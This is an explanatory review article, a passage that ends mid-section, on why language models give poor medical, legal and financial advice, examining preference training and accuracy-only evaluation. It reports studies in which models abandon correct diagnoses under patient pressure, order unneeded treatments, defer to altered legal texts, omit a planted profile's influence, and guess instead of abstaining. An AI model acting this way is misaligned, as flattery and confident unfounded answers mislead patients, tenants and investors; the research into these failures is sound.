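# Helpfulness training and answer-always evaluation as causes of failures in medical, legal and financial advice from language models

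## The shared failures and how models are trained and tested

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a financial adviser. The assistants often answer well, but they make some of the same mistakes in all three fields, and researchers disagree about why. The three scenes below are invented to illustrate the pattern.

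A man with a sore back asks which painkiller to buy at the pharmacy. He does not mention the tablets he takes every morning for something else, because he thinks they have nothing to do with his back. The assistant names a product and tells him what dose to take and for how many days.

A tenant who has just moved out asks an assistant how long her landlord may keep the deposit, but doesn't say where the flat is. The assistant replies with a number of days, cites a rule and drafts a stern letter.

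A saver asks whether to move the money in his bank account into an index fund, which tracks a whole market. He doesn't mention his credit card debt. The assistant recommends a split between shares and bonds and calculates what the money might be worth in twenty years.

Every sentence in these answers could be true for someone, but the assistant didn't ask for the facts that determine whether it applies here. Whether the painkiller is safe for this man depends on which tablets he takes in the morning, the tenant's deadline depends on where the tenant lives, and the case for investing depends on the interest on the debt.

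### Four failures

All three people asked an underspecified question, one that leaves out facts on which the right answer depends. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026; an LLM is a large language model) distinguishes such questions from vague ones, since the user's aim is clear but information about the case is missing. The gap is easy to miss because users rarely know what the model lacks, and a model can fill the gap with an assumption without saying so. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which concerns people who go to court without a lawyer, cites an earlier experiment in which models made such unstated assumptions 41.1% of the time.

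Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) give an example from finance in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*. Investors can buy one Indian mutual fund in two versions that hold the same shares but charge different fees. Over the same three years, one version returned 14.72% a year and the other 13.97%, so "what did this fund return?" has at least two correct answers. In one test, three older models received a figure with an ambiguous label from a lookup tool, and only 1 of their 162 answers included a question to the user. Most answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model given a version of the same test, pointed out the ambiguity or included a question.

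Answering such a question is not always a failure. *LexPilot* (2026), a test built on Chinese civil disputes, ranks replies by how responsibly they handle missing information. The best reply says the information is inadequate, followed by advice that covers the possible cases, generic advice that ignores the gap, and finally a flat prediction of the verdict. A list of deadlines for the most likely places would have served the tenant well enough, and a stated guess about the place would have been nearly as good. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as resigning, and its reply began "Assuming you're in California". The user can see that assumption and correct it if it is wrong.

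Another failure is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model that correctly suggested eczema may switch to shingles when the patient wrongly insists on it, even though his description of the rash hasn't changed. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated patient who pressed a mistaken diagnosis without adding any new symptom. Averaged over nine models, the leading diagnosis switched to the patient's belief in 23.2% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna switched less often, but they still did so in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively, when the mistaken illness was a close rival of the right one. A patient who only voiced doubt, without naming an illness, changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named one, so some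 of what looks like agreement may be a general readiness to back down.

Models also state doubtful claims as certain. This fault is in the wording and is separate from the error itself. An assistant that gives a tenant the wrong deadline but says to check it does less harm than one that states the same deadline flatly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong.

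The remaining failure is a missing or useless referral. A referral tells the user which kind of professional or service they need, and how soon. The evidence on how often models fail at this is mixed. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited mental-health advice from 41 models and found that 85% of answers recommended a professional, or 95% when the question came from a patient or a caregiver. In law, however, Escher and colleagues tested 23 models released since 2023 and found that they recommend lawyers less and less.

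Counting how often a model mentions a doctor reveals little about the quality of its advice, because urgency matters as much. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a test in which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool advised too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases. The scoring guide in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) also gives little credit for "see a doctor" alone. An answer gets a low mark if it sends a user with three days of chest pain to a doctor but ignores that the pain gets worse when lying down, a detail that narrows the likely causes.

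### How developers make an assistant

Developers train an assistant in stages, each with a different kind of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to the later stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, using the word that actually came next as the signal. OpenAI points out that no statement in that text is labeled true or false. After this stage the model can plausibly continue a sentence about medicine, law or money, but it does not yet behave as an assistant.

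In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model on example conversations. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes these demonstrations as examples of what a good response looks like. The model learns the form of a reply from them, including whether a reply normally starts with an answer or with a clarifying question that asks the user for a missing fact.

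Preference training uses comparisons. Raters or users see two answers to the same question and choose one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model, a second model that learns from those choices to give any answer a score. In the usual form, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so a lead of one point means that raters should choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization reaches for the same goal without the separate reward model, by training the assistant on the chosen and rejected answers themselves. In both versions the signal is what people picked. Truth enters it only so far as the people choosing could recognise the truth, and a rater who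 reads the exchange about the sore back has no way of knowing about the morning tablets.

The newest of these stages, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, replaces the rater with a rule. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the result with a known solution or runs a test on it, and the model earns a reward if the result passes. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) names mathematics, logic and code as the natural subjects because a program can verify the answers. The method also suits parts of professional work, such as calculating the tax due on a stated gain, but it is poorly suited to questions like "Should I sign this lease?"

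The mix of training stages varies between models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, notes that teams building reasoning and agent systems often skip preference training and go straight from a model that already follows instructions to checkable rewards. Two assistants that make the same mistake may therefore have been trained quite differently, which makes it harder for outsiders to trace a failure to one stage. None of the standard training signals comes from what happened after the model gave its advice, such as whether the tenant got her deposit back.

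### How researchers test professional ability

The best-known results come from licensing exams, especially their multiple-choice questions. MedQA, a standard medical test, uses questions from professional licensing exams, each with four or five options. The American legal equivalent is the Multistate Bar Exam, which *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes as 200 questions with one correct option each. That study left out the bar exam's essay parts because human marking would have cost too much. In finance, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 980 mock questions from the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification, some of which needed written answers. Most of the models passed every level.

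Unlike the three scenes, an exam question includes everything the candidate needs to answer it. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) observes that real patients seldom provide all the necessary information in a single exchange. It therefore alters medical exam questions by removing details essential to the answer and, in some versions, adding an option to decline. *RealFin* (2026) applies the same idea to accounting and tax law and finds that models often answer despite the missing information.

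Medical evaluations of language models use expert judgement more often than exam questions. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* looked at 142 evaluations and found that medical professionals judged the answers in 80, while 53 used exam questions. But using expert judges does not guarantee that a study measures uncertainty. Of the 187 studies in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 176 measured accuracy and 5 measured calibration or uncertainty. Both reviews cover published papers, so they do not show which tests developers use to steer training. That information would be more useful for determining whether training and testing cause the failures.

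Researchers increasingly grade written answers with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria weighted from −10 to +10. A rubric of this kind for the tenant's question might give 9 points for asking where the flat is and deduct 8 for stating one deadline as if it applied everywhere (these point values are invented). Some tests do give credit for caution. PRBench has a category of criteria called "Handling Uncertainty", and a rubric in *WildSEEK* (2026) withholds credit from personalised high-stakes guidance that comes with no disclaimer or referral.

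Results on the two kinds of test can differ greatly. GPT-5 passed all three levels in the trial by Patel and colleagues, while the best score on PRBench's hard finance tasks at about the same time was 0.39 out of 1. The comparison is loose, because Akyürek and colleagues chose the tasks that models did worst on for that hard set.

One difficulty with rubrics is that experts disagree. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each script. The markers had a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Nagl reports that since 2025, legal tests have converged on having an expert write a rubric and a language model apply it. This makes marking cheap enough to do at scale, and it moves part of the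 judgement to another model.

### Calibration, abstention and coverage

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it assigns 90% confidence to each of a hundred statements about deposit law, about ninety of them should be correct. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that is right half the time and always assigns 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong too often for anyone to rely on it for a medication dose.

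Abstention is declining to give a definite answer because the model does not know or because the question can't be answered as asked, as in "I can't give you the deadline until I know where the flat is." *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any refusal to answer, including refusals for safety reasons. It also allows for partial abstention, where a model answers and holds back in the same reply, as good professional advice often does.

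Coverage is the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining, so a model that answers 70 tax questions out of 100 and declines the rest has a coverage of 70%. There is a trade-off between high coverage and low error. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow's 1970 work on the "reject option", a rule for when a classifier should decline to decide because a mistake would be worse than a refusal. In the simplest version for a language model, the model answers only if its confidence is above a cut-off. With a higher cut-off, the model answers fewer questions, and a smaller share of those answers are wrong if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

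OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show that the choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Accuracy-only scoring, which gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, puts the older model ahead. But about 76% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 54% for the newer model. The newer model's lower error rate does not prove that it is better at telling which questions to leave unanswered, because it answered only half as many. For that reason, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for comparing error rates at the same coverage.

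### The dispute

Researchers dispute where the failures come from. Some blame preference training and exam-style tests, arguing that raters reward agreement and assurance and that the tests reward guessing. Others place the origin earlier, in pretraining, or outside training, in the commercial advantage of an assistant that answers directly. Some people doubt that directness is a fault on balance, since many users cannot afford a professional. It is also unclear whether one cause can explain the failures in all three fields, because models readily refer patients to professionals but seem to refer tenants less and less. The right remedy depends on the cause. A test that gives credit for abstaining should change what models do if the scoring is at fault. If the problem lies with the raters, such a test will do little while the reward model still scores confident replies higher. Developers would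 then have to change the reward itself, perhaps by judging whole conversations or by borrowing the professions' own rules on when to ask questions and when to refer.

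## The view that preference training is the cause

On this view, raters make many small choices that together teach an assistant to sound sure, and to agree, far more often than the raters themselves would have wanted. For example, two draft replies to the man with the sore back might name the same painkiller and dose, with only one adding that it may not suit someone who takes other medicines. A rater who finds the shorter reply clearer picks it, and nothing in the exchange suggests a mistake.

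*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that preference training favours confident assertion because raters like complete, polished replies and mark down those that admit uncertainty. Its example is an assistant that promises a parcel in three to five business days without access to any shipping records. The argument is philosophical and offers no new data, but it separates calibration from wording. A model might give 70% confidence to each of fifty answers and get exactly 35 right, which is perfect calibration, but still state all fifty as fact and mislead users with the 15 wrong ones.

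### From a slight preference to a habit

Two formulas explain how a mild preference could become a strong habit. The first is the reward model's formula from the previous section, solved for the scores. If P is the probability that raters choose answer A over answer B, the gap in reward is

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters pick the confident one of two equally correct answers 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

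The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. At the optimum, the probability of an answer y is

p(y) ∝ p0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Here p0(y) is the probability of that answer before preference training, and β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows more drift. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the confident answer over the hedged one by exp(0.405/β). With β = 0.1 that is about 58, so an assistant that used to give the confident answer half the time now gives it about 98% of the time.

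| β | Odds multiplied by | Confident answers if 50% before | Confident answers if 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 86% |

When β is 1 and the starting split is even, the assistant reproduces the raters' 60% split. With the same starting split and a lower β, the assistant's split is more lopsided than the raters'.

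The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly and that training reaches its optimum, though real training only approximates both. It also assumes that the two answers are equally correct. If confident answers are wrong more often and raters catch enough of the errors, the gap shrinks or changes sign. Raters can catch a wrong capital city more easily than a wrong filing deadline, so this correction is probably weakest in professional advice.

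Leng and colleagues reported in 2024 that reward models favour stated confidence, which is the bias the example depends on. There is a fuller analysis of how such a bias arises and when training makes it worse, but it is about agreement with users rather than confidence.

### When agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which the user holds a false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". Each possible reply either endorses the belief or corrects it.

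Let q be the share of endorsing replies before preference training. Let m1 be the average of exp(r/β) over the endorsing replies, and m0 the same average over the correcting ones. After training, the share of endorsing replies is

q·m1 / (q·m1 + (1 − q)·m0)

so agreement grows exactly when m1 is larger than m0. If training is light, the condition is simpler still: agreement grows when endorsing replies have the higher average reward.

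The change also depends on the starting model. It is proportional to q(1 − q), which is close to zero if the model almost always corrects the user before preference training. Preference training therefore has little effect on a model that firmly knows the answer.

More training does not always mean more agreement, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring replies. To illustrate the paper's construction with invented numbers, suppose every endorsing reply scores 1, while corrections score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the tenth time. Endorsing replies have the higher average, and with β = 2 their share rises from 50% to 55%. With β = 0.5 it falls to 15%, because the few corrections that score 3 get most of the weight.

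The theorem holds for any trait that a reply either has or lacks, so it would cover giving a dose without asking about other medicines. But Shapira and colleagues measured only agreement.

Training of this kind can amplify a tilt in the reward but cannot create one, so the tilt must come from the comparisons that pair an endorsing reply with a correcting one. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap between endorsing and correcting replies equals the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over these pairs, where P is the probability that raters choose the endorsing reply.

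Raters may prefer agreement in a bare majority of comparisons and still train a reward model that, on average, favours correction. Suppose endorsing replies win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 2% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because agreeing there could hurt someone. They win 54% of all comparisons, yet their average reward is slightly lower than that of correcting replies, because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preference in the other nine.

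Early evidence that raters favour agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Sharma and colleagues released in 2023. According to Shapira and colleagues, it found that raters were more likely to prefer answers closer to the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater may find such an answer more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that if shared mistakes matter much, the preference for agreement should be strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the replies, as when a patient gives a thumbs-up to advice about his own symptoms.

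Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief:

λ = β ln(m1/m0) if m1 is larger than m0, and 0 otherwise

If every endorsing reply leads by 0.405, the penalty is 0.405 and the odds return to their starting value. They prove that this penalty produces the assistant closest to the ordinary result of training, among all assistants that agree no more than the starting model did. The penalty should therefore change everything else that preference training taught as little as possible.

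They have not tested the full correction, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction requires a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement by tone or omission, and a developer who knows which beliefs are false. Knowing this is easy for the belief about muscle and fat, but much harder when a tenant is wrong about a rule that varies from place to place. The penalty also does not remove any sycophancy the model had before preference training.

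To measure how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies to each of several thousand prompts built on standard factual questions, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Correcting replies scored higher on average for most prompts, but endorsing replies scored higher for roughly 30 to 40% of them. That share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?".

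They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They had a fixed model write N replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, the selected replies endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. In a separate comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning endorsed mistakes more often than the supervised model it started from.

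One weakness of the experiment is that the reward models may have been scoring an encouraging style as well as agreement. Shapira and colleagues produced the endorsing replies by instructing a model to be supportive, and they did not control for length or tone. Commercial developers often use larger, private reward models, which could favor endorsing replies more or less strongly than the ones tested.

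### Patients, investors and official texts

Emergency medicine allows a direct test of agreement under pressure, since patients do ask for treatment they don't need. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the role of doctor. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also played the patient in every conversation and would not accept a refusal. The patient asked for opioids for a strained back, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. The doctor model had the relevant guideline in its instructions. Each conversation ran for ten exchanges, and the patient used one of five tactics, such as fear, persistence or an appeal to a supposed journal article.

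Across 1,425 conversations, the rate of agreeing to the unneeded treatment ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Three of the tested models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, also judged the transcripts by majority vote. On a sample of 95, their verdicts on whether the doctor had given way matched those of two physicians almost perfectly. The rate varied little by tactic, from 35.1% to 39.3%. It varied more by request, from 27.2% for opioids to 37.9% for antibiotics and 44.0% for CT scans. GPT-5 never agreed to opioids or antibiotics but ordered the scan 52% of the time.

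Peng and colleagues suggest that the harm from opioids is vivid and the harm from a needless scan is diffuse. That would fit raters who punish agreement only when they can see the danger, but it would fit separate safety training equally well. The test may also have contributed, because it instructed the doctor model to treat patient satisfaction as important but balance it against sound advice. Preference training cannot explain the range from 0% to 100% unless that training differed between models, and the study does not record whether it did.

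*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tests the theory more directly, in finance. Powdthavee predicted that a model trained to please would soften its warnings for an investor who was already enthusiastic. He registered the prediction in advance, then ran 3,360 conversations with seven models about twelve investments, some of them fraudulent. On a scale from 0 to 5, warnings about the high-risk schemes averaged 4.64 for enthusiastic investors and 4.57 for neutral ones, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one he predicted. None of the models endorsed a fraud at the outset, but 13 to 14% of lay people in the same advisory role did.

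The models responded differently when the investor kept pushing back. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points and Llama's by 0.79, while Claude's and Gemini's grew slightly stronger. Powdthavee suggests that safety training may override the tendency to please users when the signs of fraud are clear, but his experiment does not test that explanation. A scheme with impossible returns is also an easy case. The saver with credit card debt is asking about a respectable fund, and any harm would come from the assistant going along with a poor plan.

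Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) examined subtler pressure in *The Price of Agreement*. The researchers, who work at Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, tested eight models on questions about company filings. When a user rejected the model's answer, accuracy usually fell a little or not at all. It fell much further when the prompt contained an invented user profile whose preferences pointed towards a wrong answer. On one of the two question sets, GPT-5.2 went from 87% to 49% and Gemini 3 Pro from 83% to 24%. Depending on the model, 52% to 85% of the wrong answers did not mention the profile's influence. Open disagreement sometimes caused large drops too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87% to 45% when the user proposed a different answer.

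Sycophancy could explain why a model follows a profile, but so could a tendency to treat everything in the prompt as relevant. The legal evidence has the same ambiguity. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, studied deference to official-looking texts, with no user pressing for a particular answer. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another. Seven models answered them with no documents, with the correct documents, and with documents altered to point towards a wrong option. The instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading material. For comparison, the models also answered medical exam questions with altered background text.

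| Model | Law, no documents | Law, correct documents | Law, altered documents | Medicine, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 54.8% |
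| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so most of the models did worse than chance on the altered legal documents. The models that scored highest without documents were among the most easily misled. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more fragile in law than in medicine, but four of the seven scored lower on the altered medical text. The contrast depends mainly on the two GPT-OSS models.

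Deferring to a forged regulation is also a different fault from flattering a client. A human adviser who was given a convincing but false version of a statute might make the same mistake. A model could learn this deference from any training that rewards using supplied documents, even if no human rater ever preferred agreeable answers.

### Agreement without a known cause

The main objection to using the four professional studies as evidence about training is that they all test finished assistants. An assistant that orders the needless scan could have learned to give in from its pretraining text, from the example conversations or from raters' choices, and the instructions in the test could have encouraged it further. Peng and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback only as a possible contributor. Shapira and colleagues describe the earlier research linking it to sycophancy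 as "mostly observational".

Their own selection experiment is a partial answer to the objection. The same model writes all the replies, and the only change is how strongly the reward model selects among them. Agreement rose or fell in the direction the measured tilt predicted, which is good evidence that a tilted reward can cause sycophancy. The comparison between the supervised model and its reinforcement-trained successor also supports this, but it covers a single pair of models. OpenAI also blamed preference signals for a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. That explanation concerns a real product, but it is a company's account of its own mistake.

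All of this evidence comes from general assistants, and the experiments used mostly factual questions. To extend it to professional advice, researchers would have to score replies to the headache patient or the eager investor with the reward model that trained the assistant, and developers of commercial assistants rarely let outsiders do that. Without those scores, the theory is also hard to refute. Powdthavee's result counts against the simple claim that a model trained to please will endorse whatever the user wants. But nobody has measured the reward on his fraud cases, so the result does not count against the conditional version, in which agreement grows only where it earns a higher reward.

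A more decisive experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same professional conversations, one with the ordinary reward and one with the agreement penalty, and test both on the insistent patient. If the penalised copy refused the scan and the other ordered it, preference training would be the likely cause, at least for that model. The same design could test the failure to ask questions, for which the evidence is weaker. Shapira and colleagues compared endorsements with corrections, and their experiments don't show whether reward models score "Do you take any other medicines?" below a confident dose.

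## The view that exam-style evaluation is the cause

Some researchers blame the tests more than the raters. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that models keep guessing because guessing raises the scores developers care about. The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The paper's theorems on pretraining explain why models make false statements, and its argument about tests explains why later training doesn't get rid of them.

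### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. Under accuracy-only scoring, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer must have some chance of earning the point.

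Scoring by accuracy alone can rank a model that guesses above an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models each know the answers to 60. One guesses on the other 40 and gets a quarter of them right, so it finishes with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The other leaves the 40 blank and finishes with 60 right and none wrong. The guesser is ten points ahead on accuracy. If the test deducted a third of a point for each wrong answer, the two would tie, and any larger penalty would put the cautious model first.

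The advantage of guessing on tests explains how models behave only if developers use test scores to decide what to build. Kalai and colleagues say that developers do this throughout their work, when they choose training data, model designs and training methods. A team choosing between the two imaginary models by accuracy would release the one that guesses, and might also discard useful safeguards. When the researchers made four leading models abstain whenever two of a model's own answers disagreed, the models made fewer errors but also scored lower on accuracy.

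### What popular tests reward

To see how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined four well-known leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several tests. SWE-bench, which covers programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, each rank models on a single test. The four leaderboards use ten different tests in total, and nine of them give a model virtually no credit for saying that it doesn't know.

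The exception is WildBench, which uses real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model marks each reply out of 10. The marking instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or made-up details. Kalai and colleagues infer from these instructions that "I don't know" may score below an answer that is partly false, but they did not check how the grading model treats such replies. By the same reasoning, a reply that only asked the tenant where her flat is could score below one that stated the wrong deadline.

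WildBench matters more to professional advice than its place in the survey suggests, because it comes closest to what people do with an assistant. Its graders judge helpfulness rather than accuracy alone, as human raters do in preference training, so the explanation based on evaluation starts to overlap with the one based on helpfulness training.

The survey is small and dates from June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard has since stopped updating. The survey also covers only the most visible rankings. The wider HELM collection includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct option. Humanity's Last Exam reports how far a model's stated confidence departs from its accuracy, though it ranks models mainly by accuracy. The same incentive appears in tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian,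 2026) cites a finding that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

People sometimes ignore the abstentions that a test records. The grader for SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from the first section, sorts every reply into correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*), but many reports quote only the share correct. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on all 4,326 questions, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction to guess if unsure, because only right answers would earn credit.

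| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, the two models rank in the same order on accuracy as in OpenAI's earlier figures, although the numbers differ. When the prompt also states that a blank answer scores zero, GPT-5-mini answers nearly every question and is slightly more accurate than the other model.

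The table also helps with the earlier doubt that a model may abstain often without singling out the answers likely to be wrong. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its abstentions fell by 61.7 points but its right answers rose by only 5.8. Assuming its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on about 9% of the extra questions, compared with 43% of those it answered in the first run. On that assumption, it had mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong.

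### Licensing exams

A multiple-choice licensing exam scored on accuracy encourages a model to guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. It also can't reward a model for asking for missing information, because its questions already include all the details the candidate needs.

A medical licensing question would mention the man's morning tablets, a bar-exam question would supply the facts that decide the tenant's case, and an exam for financial analysts would list the saver's credit card debt. In case-holding questions, another common legal format, the model has no client to question. It reads a passage from a judgment that cites an earlier case and chooses which of several statements gives that case's ruling.

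But these exams penalize only needless questions. A model that asks only when a fact is missing would answer every exam question directly and lose no points. Two models with the same exam score could therefore behave very differently with the tenant, so the exams better explain why developers overlook the failure to ask than how it starts.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* applies the point to people who go to court without a lawyer. It argues that the main legal tests, such as LegalBench and LEXam, give models facts that a legal expert has already selected and ordered. LEXam, for example, draws its questions from real law school exams. Much of a lawyer's work is finding the relevant facts in a confused story, which these tests don't require. The paper calls the scores an upper bound because they show how well a model reasons when someone else has prepared the case.

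Many people who need legal advice have no lawyer. About three-quarters of the civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one party without one. In 2013, 98% of tenants in New York eviction proceedings had no lawyer. Chief judges and court clerks surveyed by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, reported that people without lawyers leave out important facts and bury others in long narratives.

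The paper also reports a small experiment in which three small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 answered 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, altered with typing errors or irrelevant descriptions of scenery around the text. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. This is some evidence that scores on tidy questions may not carry over to messy ones. But the experiment did not remove any facts that the answers depended on, and it counted only right answers, so declining to answer would have scored the same as answering wrongly. It therefore cannot show whether models that do better on legal exams are worse at noticing what a client has left out.

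Exam-style evaluation explains some of the remaining failures better than others. A multiple-choice test scores only the option chosen, so a model gains nothing by wording a doubtful answer cautiously. The options also rarely include referring the client to someone else. Sycophancy is harder to explain this way, because no patient or investor argues with the candidate during a licensing exam. A model trained to score well on exams might even learn to keep a correct answer under pressure.

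### How a score could change a model

Testing a finished model does not change it, and OpenAI concedes in its summary of the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Tests could therefore cause failures only indirectly, by influencing which models developers choose or through training that rewards the same things as the tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) treats these as separate influences, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

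The evidence on training rewards is more direct. GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, is both a popular test and a source of training material. Training on checkable answers like these never rewards a model for declining to answer. Ravikumar cites Yin and colleagues, who found that training on GSM8K made models more likely to call on software tools that were not available, even though the training had not involved tools. He also cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who tested abstention on 20 datasets and found that training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. That figure comes from two pairs of models, each with one reasoning model and one without the extra training.

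Both results suggest that a model that learns to always answer on some tasks can carry that habit over to others. If so, a model trained on mathematics problems that contain all the information needed to solve them might also give a tenant a deadline without being told where the tenant lives. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* relies on the same 24% figure when it warns that training for better legal reasoning could make models less safe for people without lawyers. However, neither result comes from professional advice, and two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

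These findings also concern rewards during training, so they don't depend on public leaderboards. The evidence that developers select models that guess is weaker, because Kalai and colleagues document how public tests score abstentions but not which candidate models developers rejected, or why. In their own comparison, GPT-5-mini without special instructions was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI either was willing to accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors or didn't give that score much weight.

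This example is consistent with a moderate version of the theory. Developers can care about errors and still find it harder to justify a cautious model when most published rankings count its caution as failure. Ravikumar takes roughly this position and calls reform of the tests necessary but not sufficient. A new scoring rule would change which models look best, but it would change what a model learns only if developers also used the rule as a training reward or to choose their methods.

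### Medical tests that reward caution

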